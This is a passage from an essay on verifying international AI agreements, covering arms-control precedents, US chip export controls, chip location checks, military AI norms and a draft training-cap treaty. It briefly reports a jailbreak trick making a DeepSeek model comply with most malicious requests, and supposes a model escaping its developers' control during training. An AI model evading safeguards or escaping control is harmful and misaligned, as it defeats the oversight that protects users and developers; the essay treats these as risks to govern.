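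The INF Treaty does not either, because both sides kept other missiles that could reach the same targets. But it does show that negotiators can make the trade-off less severe. The banned missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections came more from bureaucratic habit than from real danger. Political change may have helped. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, which summarises Vaynman's 2026 book, says that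 uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The START treaties covered weapons that had no substitute, and both sides accepted inspectors at nuclear bases. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, though the host could cover them to hide their design. But these treaties limited how many weapons each side deployed and left both largely free to develop better ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this difference important because development is harder to observe than deployment and harder to reverse once a rival discovers it.

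The Washington Naval Treaty is the most serious challenge to the claim, but the paper's discussion of precedents omits it. Battleships were the main measure of naval power in 1922, and no other weapon could yet replace them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their total tonnage and limit each new ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, which restricted what their designers could develop. Coe and Vaynman explain that this worked without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories could switch to military production and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was.

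The naval treaty counts against the claim even though it capped a mature weapon and left every navy with battleships, because most proposals for AI would also cap the size of systems and leave existing ones in place. The treaty restrained the naval race for over a decade, until political changes in Japan and Germany undid it. The claim holds for bans on developing a decisive new weapon but is too strong for caps whose violation would be large, slow and visible. The idea of a substitute is also so loose that a defender of the claim can use it to explain away many counterexamples after the fact.

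The paper supports its claim with an appendix that it presents as a full list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, but the list has errors. It gives the biological convention's means of verification as "National Technical Means", a state's own methods of watching from outside, such as satellites. The convention has no verification provisions at all, as the paper's main text correctly says. The appendix also lists national technical means as the only verification for START I and New START, although both had on-site inspections. It omits the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two had agreed on ways to measure explosions on site. It put a verified cap on an activity that weapons development required, though it did not stop that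 development.

These mistakes make the great powers look more hostile to inspection than they have been. Correcting them does not provide an example of a major power giving up development of a weapon it considered essential. National technical means also depend on some cooperation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned deliberate concealment from them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that similar wording could keep large data centres visible.

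### The end of New START

The inspections that the United States and Russia had accepted ended as their relations worsened. The two countries paused visits under New START in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

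For nearly six years before New START expired, its limits had no on-site verification. The United States could still count Russian silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors had gone there to count.

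## Export controls on AI chips and models

New START limited two states that already had nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is meant to keep other states from getting them. It recognises the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and these five promise not to help anyone else acquire one. All other members promise not to build or acquire them, and they let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear facilities. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons.

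AI has no treaty like the NPT, but since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips out of China. The controls reproduce one part of the NPT, the rule that countries with the technology must not help others make it. China, however, has not promised to forgo anything, no agency inspects its data centres, and the United States has no obligation to supply it with civilian chips or to restrain itself. What China can buy depends on American policy, which has changed direction several times.

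### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. These companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments can control the supply. They can do so without restricting ordinary electronics, since the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 chips.

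American export controls cover both chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra thinks the machines give more durable leverage, because a buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, while a country with a full set of machines can make its own chips for years. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories struggle to mass-produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better. Belfield worries less about stockpiles, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months, so a stockpile would only temporarily make up for the loss of a steady supply.

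### How the rules have changed

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most capable AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it widened the rules to close loopholes (*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). Allies that make chips or chipmaking tools later adopted some of the controls.

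In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to extend these controls worldwide, requiring licences to export advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *New export control rule regulates global diffusion of artificial intelligence*, the rule also covered the weights of some advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

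Policy towards China then went back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, but it allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In September it issued a rule to stop blacklisted companies from buying through their affiliates. It suspended this rule after trade talks in which China suspended new limits on rare earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

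The largest relaxation came in January 2026 and concerned the H200, a much stronger chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with a review of each application on its merits. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, required the buyer to screen its customers, an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States, and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

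Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it allowed the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

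Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. The company announced this on 17 November, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Huang had faced scrutiny over ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

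### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips abroad by renting computing power over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. For years, American rules governed the sale of chips but not this kind of remote use.

Chinese companies may also have obtained Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, after Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that sales to any company headquartered in China needed a licence, wherever the buyer was located, and that this had been the law since 2023.

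A rule of 16 November 2026 extended US export controls to remote access. Suppliers now need a licence for any large data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

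*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. This makes the regime harder to enforce. Customs officers can look for a crate of chips, but a data centre operator has to find out who its customers really are, and a Chinese developer can hide behind a front company.

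China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026), and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end that month. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle the dispute over chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

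### Chips that report their location

Once a dealer has sold a chip, the exporter has little way of knowing where it goes. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone on to another country. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording each transfer in a registry. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and its biggest customers, would be enough to start the registry. The last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, and inspectors would check a random sample of sites. Under a treaty, the same records could help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

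Later chips could prove roughly where they are. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds comes from at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 750 kilometres away, while a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby. Belfield says that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but the delay would actually be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to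 detect.

The method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in a machine near the server. It also shows only where a chip is, so it would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Malaysia. Belfield describes a stronger measure in which a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new digital certificate. The buyer's data centre would then depend on a foreign authority every day, giving the buyer another reason to prefer domestically made chips. One bill before the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

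### How much the controls have slowed China

Much of the published evidence on this question comes through Anthropic, which wants stricter controls. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of the plans of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. The analysis predicts that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra's testimony of December 2025 suggests a wider gap. It describes the best American chips as around four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and produced in probably a hundred times the quantity. Together these figures would make the American advantage about 400 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for 2026 in the analysis of company plans. The estimates differ in date and scope, but a discrepancy this large shows that outsiders know little about Chinese output.

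China also has access to more chips than it makes. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The present ratio depends partly on smuggling, and nobody has a reliable total for it. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which is about as much as Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the third quarter of 2026. It is now hard to maintain that diversion is relatively small, which Belfield reported in 2024 as the finding of most assessments.

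Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones despite the shortage of chips. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead, but says such estimates are uncertain. It thinks closing the loopholes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

A rough calculation gives a similar range. Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, and one country has *R* times as much computing power as another. If both devote the same share of it to their largest runs, the second country reaches a run of a given size later by about

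ln *R* / ln *g* years

According to Belfield's figures, training runs grew 10,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), or about tenfold a year. He thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, which would be a little under fourfold a year. With an *R* of 11, the delay is about 12 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one.

The actual gap seems to be shorter than this. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently or concentrating them on fewer projects, and they have also had access to illicit and rented chips. They can also gain some of the capability of other developers' models without repeating the training.

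### How models spread without chips

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish its weights. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have stopped this, because its controls on weights applied only to closed models. Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models, so models no longer spread only from the United States. According to Anthropic, American government testers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic also sees signs that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private. If they do, fewer outsiders will get powerful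 AI, but rivals will know less about what China has.

A state can also steal the weights of a closed model. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, whose fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Chip controls do not protect weights, but they limit how many copies a thief can run at once.

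The third method is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival has in effect paid for much of the work of finding good answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. As an injured party and a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, but it also cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called the practice a "back door" on which the country's AI developers depend.

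Distillation still requires computing power, so chip controls can slow it down. An imitator also has to repeat it whenever the leader releases a better model, and one that relied on distillation alone would probably stay behind. Defenders have few good ways to stop it. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, but companies can hide their ownership by using fraudulent accounts. Anthropic now wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

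### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

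Chip controls work slowly, by making it harder for foreigners to train models in the future. The June order took a finished product away from a domestic company and its customers. In the taxonomy of Emery-Xu and colleagues, it moved American policy from controlling proliferation towards controlling deployment. It could also prevent distillation, which chip rules cannot do, by making the model unavailable. But such an order comes too late if someone has already copied the weights, and it would not have affected an open-weight model that people had downloaded.

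### A treaty that offers chips in return for safeguards

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would supply part of the bargain that the current controls lack. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set standards for how countries regulate their most advanced AI and check whether each country met them. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that did. This condition follows Article III of the NPT, which lets members export nuclear material and equipment only if the IAEA can apply its safeguards. A country that failed could regain access by changing its rules.

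The agreement would grow out of existing export controls. Members would first set up the registry and audits, then require chips with built-in security features such as location checks, and only then begin to withhold chips from countries that stayed outside. Belfield expects the countries that make the chips to support this because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut their own rules. Buyers would have a reason to comply as long as they needed each new generation of chips. (Belfield also proposes a project in which the United States and its allies would develop advanced AI together.)

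This would be more generous to China than a ban because it would let China earn access. The American offer of H200 chips in 2026 was a limited test of whether such access is attractive. Its conditions covered who would use the chips, but not how China regulated its developers. Even so, Beijing refused most deliveries because it preferred to build demand for Chinese chips, according to Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The offer was not a full test of Belfield's idea, because the H200 was an older chip and Washington could have withdrawn the offer at any time. A treaty that guaranteed access to the best chips would be worth more. But its appeal would fall as Chinese chips improved, and the agency that would run the checks does not exist.

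### Arguments for and against strict controls

Anthropic's main argument for strict controls is that whoever first builds a powerful model gets to use it first. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners its Claude Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. The company also thinks that a close race pushes developers to release models without enough testing, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety with America if America were well ahead.

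The last point is the weakest. A large lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that it would also make the United States want an agreement less.

The usual objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Huang defended sales on these grounds, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, and that its chipmakers are falling further behind Nvidia. Both may be right, since a country can become more determined to make chips while lacking the machines to do it well. Beijing's refusal of the H200s weakens Huang's argument, because American sales cannot keep China dependent on American chips if the Chinese government tells companies not to buy them. The frequent changes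 in American policy may have been the worst approach, because each ban gave Chinese companies a reason to find other suppliers, and they got better chips in the meantime whenever the controls were relaxed.

A second objection is that export controls are unfair. Critics of the NPT have long complained that it divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Belfield expects similar complaints about chips from large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The division is in some ways sharper for AI. Non-nuclear states signed the NPT and got a right to civilian technology in return, while the five countries singled out in November 2026 learned from an American regulation that their imports would need a licence. Washington still needs their help, because Singapore and Malaysia are the ones investigating what happened to chips on their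 territory. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that the country will not let itself be used to evade export controls. Its willingness to enforce them may depend on how many chips it can still buy.

The controls also leave the leading country free to race. The NPT obliges its five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have often ignored this, but American chip controls contain no similar promise. American companies may buy as many chips as they can afford and train models of any size. A longer lead would give them time to make their systems safer, but they could also use that time to extend the lead, and China could not tell which they were doing. The June order showed that the US government can stop an American developer at short notice. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and because it was not part of an agreement, it gave China no reason to slow down in return.

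## Rules on how states use AI

Norms of use can limit what the leading country does with its own AI, which export controls do not. Since 2023 governments have agreed on several such norms, most of them about weapons. None provides for inspectors, so compliance depends on other pressures.

### How a norm can work without inspectors

The 1925 protocol against gas warfare banned only the use of gas. It had no inspections and did not stop the major powers from stockpiling gas, but in the Second World War the main European armies almost entirely refrained from using it on one another. Each side expected the other to retaliate with gas, and each would have known within hours if the other had started.

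This kind of reciprocity works only if other states can see a violation. As in Coe and Vaynman's model of inspections, the more a state can gain by cheating, the more likely detection has to be. If other states have a 5 percent chance of noticing a violation and identifying the culprit, the loss they impose in response has to be more than 20 times the violator's gain.

Even if the victim does not retaliate, a violator can lose its reputation, and with it the help of allies and the goodwill of neutral countries. This is usually a weaker deterrent than retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

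Training can lead armies to follow a rule even when no outsider is monitoring them. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that armies avoided gas in the Second World War partly because their officers had planned for other kinds of fighting and were poorly prepared to use it. An army that trains its officers to approve each target, and buys weapons designed for that approval, would also need time to change its habits. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But "appropriate" is vague, and the department can rewrite the directive.

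### Which uses outsiders can see

The use of AI in a strike is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which seismometers around the world register, or a gas attack, which leaves residues in soil and in its victims. Investigators can collect the wreckage of a drone, but it may not show whether a person chose the target. If drones keep finding new targets while the enemy is jamming their radio links, they are probably choosing for themselves, though an operator may have picked the targets before losing contact.

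AI that works inside a headquarters leaves even less evidence. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target marked by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account. Outsiders heard about the practice only because insiders described it, since the bombs would have done the same damage after a longer review.

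The victim of a cyberattack sees the damage but may not learn who caused it, or whether AI agents acted on their own. States also cannot easily compare their cyber arsenals beforehand. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that explosives still work after an inspector has counted them, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy. An opponent who knows which software flaw a weapon exploits can fix it.

### Declarations on military AI

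In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. They promise to review the legality of their military AI, test it, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapons. Endorsing states meet to compare their practices, but nobody checks whether they keep their promises.

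Most of these promises describe what a competent military would want anyway, because a commander gains nothing from a weapon that attacks the wrong target. That makes them easy to keep in peacetime, but they would be harder to keep in a war, when thorough testing would delay a weapon the army needed immediately.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with a wider group of states. The summits' documents are also voluntary and have no verification system.

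| Summit | Document | States endorsing at the summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of about 85 attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of them. China accepted the first document, which contained little more than general principles, but not the second, which was more specific and included human control over nuclear weapons decisions. By 2026 the United States had also dropped out. A change of government in Washington may explain this better than any change in the military value of AI, but the withdrawal still shows how easily a state can abandon a voluntary commitment.

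### Human control over nuclear weapons

Two months after the Seoul summit, China accepted a narrower version of the nuclear rule. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting, and they signed no agreement. The commitment therefore has political weight but no legal force. Neither side can check whether the other complies.

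The Lima statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but does not clearly cover the information behind it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. A 1983 false alarm shows why the difference could be important. A Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. If software did his job and passed its conclusion to a president with a few minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision but would have less chance of noticing the mistake.

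An inspector checking the pledge would need to see how warnings and launch orders pass through a rival's command system. That knowledge would also help the inspector's government disable the system, so neither government is likely to allow such inspections. The pledge therefore depends mainly on leaders' interest in keeping control of their most dangerous weapons. This interest is strong in peacetime, but a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders has a reason to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

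### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a UN definition of autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

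Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already covered these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states weakened the proposal during the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Around 2 a.m., the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped any mention of prohibitions.

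The conference therefore gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument whose legal status states will settle later. For now, the decision limits no weapons, so there is nothing to verify. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favorably. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Activists say that, in a few cases, armies have already used drones that choose their own targets. During two more years of talks, armies could build their plans around such weapons, which would make a ban harder to accept.

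Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008. They could write stronger rules without a Russian or American veto, but Russia, the United States and China did not join.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A drone with a camera, a processor and a radio link can be programmed to attack a possible target immediately or to wait for an operator to confirm it. The hardware is the same either way, and the drone's owner can switch between the two with a software update or even a single setting. An inspector who examines the drone therefore cannot know how it will behave later that day. Some weapons already offer both options, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles and can fire automatically or wait for an operator's permission.

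The missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987 were easier to check than drones, because a software update could not change a missile's size. A drone's processor could produce a signed digital fingerprint of its software for inspectors to compare with that of an approved version. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the drone had no second processor, and repeat the check on very large numbers of small, mobile machines. The army would need permission to change the software, though it might have to adapt to new jamming within days. Inspectors who saw how the drone recognised its targets would also learn how to deceive it.

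In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. A weapon would record its sensor data and the operator's commands. The state would keep this record secret but give a treaty organisation its digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. If another state complained about an attack, the accused state could release the record and show that it was unaltered. This would protect military secrets better than routine inspections. However, a state could leave an illegal attack out of the system or falsify the record before submitting the fingerprint. A record that somebody pressed a button would not show that the person thought about the target.

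*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. According to the report, detailed regulation of mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons, faces severe political challenges as well as technical ones. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty might have to govern even very sensitive uses in detail. A cruder rule, such as a cap on the number of large armed drones, would be easier to check, but it would not control how autonomous the drones were.

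### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, covers civilian as well as government risks, and AI companies signed it alongside states. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Dutch government's copy a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

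Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know about, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and to work on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

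The declaration is a political statement that sets no penalties and no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. The French presidency's published version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian one does not.

Still, this pledge is easier to check than the military ones. Outside evaluators can test a company's model and perhaps its shutdown procedure, and employees can report a broken promise. No foreign evaluator has similar access to an army's targeting software. But developers who dislike the terms can refuse to sign, and those who sign help decide when outside testing is appropriate.

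### Do norms hold when they are costly?

Sceptics think that states follow such norms only when they lose little by doing so. A 1995 protocol to the convention under which the Geneva talks take place bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States have largely complied with it, but armies had many other ways to disable soldiers. Landmines were harder to give up. More than 160 states joined the treaty banning them, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided that they might need mines and withdrew. Autonomy could be even harder to give up, because a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link.

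Defenders of norms reply that nuclear restraint has also depended on norms. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though no inspector could have prevented it. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan also refrained, even though their opponents had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo had developed which led American officials to see nuclear use as unacceptable. Sceptics can answer that the weapons would have been of little military use in these wars and might have drawn in the other superpower. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the historical record does not clearly show how much each one mattered.

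Even a strong nuclear taboo would be an uncertain guide to autonomous weapons, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while autonomy comes in degrees. A missile may home in on a ship that an officer selected, and a drone may search a whole district for anything that looks like a tank. An army can move from one to the other in small steps, none of them an obvious violation. The rule on nuclear launch is more likely to hold because its boundary is clearer and most leaders would give up little by following it, but outsiders would struggle to detect a violation.

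An imperfect norm may still be useful. It gives an officer grounds to refuse an order and helps allies press one another to test their weapons properly. These effects are strongest in countries where officers and journalists can speak freely, so the norm may restrain some rivals more than others.

### Risks that rules of use do not reach

Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the incentives or the situation around it. Rules of use mainly address misuse and accidents involving systems already in service. They do much less about accidents during development, such as a model escaping its developers' control in training or testing, before any army has decided how to use it. The Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms during training is a response to this problem, but it does not limit what companies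 may train.

Research can also produce dangerous knowledge even when no one intends a forbidden use. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, were not trying to make weapons when they used AI to search for toxic molecules, and they found 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted many others would be far more toxic. A ban on chemical warfare applies to anyone who uses these molecules as weapons, but it did not stop the researchers from finding them.

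Structural risks can grow even if every state obeys the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop that suggested AI could undermine nuclear stability even between the United States and China. For example, if AI helped one side find the other's missile submarines, the other might prepare to launch sooner for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. A human could still make every launch decision, but would have less time and more reason to fear waiting.

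Rules of use also do not slow the competition to build better systems. A state can develop fully autonomous weapons and keep them ready while requiring human approval for each attack, much as the European powers kept gas they did not use. Because it could drop the requirement in a crisis with a software update, its rivals have good reason to build the same capability. Limits on development would address this competition more directly, and they may be easier to verify because data centres, unlike drones, stay in one place. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

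## A draft treaty to cap AI training

Limits on development would apply before anyone has a dangerous system to misuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is one of the most detailed plans for such limits. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, published the report in November 2025. Its draft agreement has fifteen articles and would stop every country from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

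MIRI thinks that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The case for the draft needs only a weaker claim, that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Its authors concede that the political will does not yet exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

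### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The draft starts with the United States and China because they lead in AI and neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore bring in other countries by offering them access to AI chips and, if necessary, threatening sanctions. Taiwan, the main chipmaker, could take part without signing, as it already does with the NPT by letting the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities.

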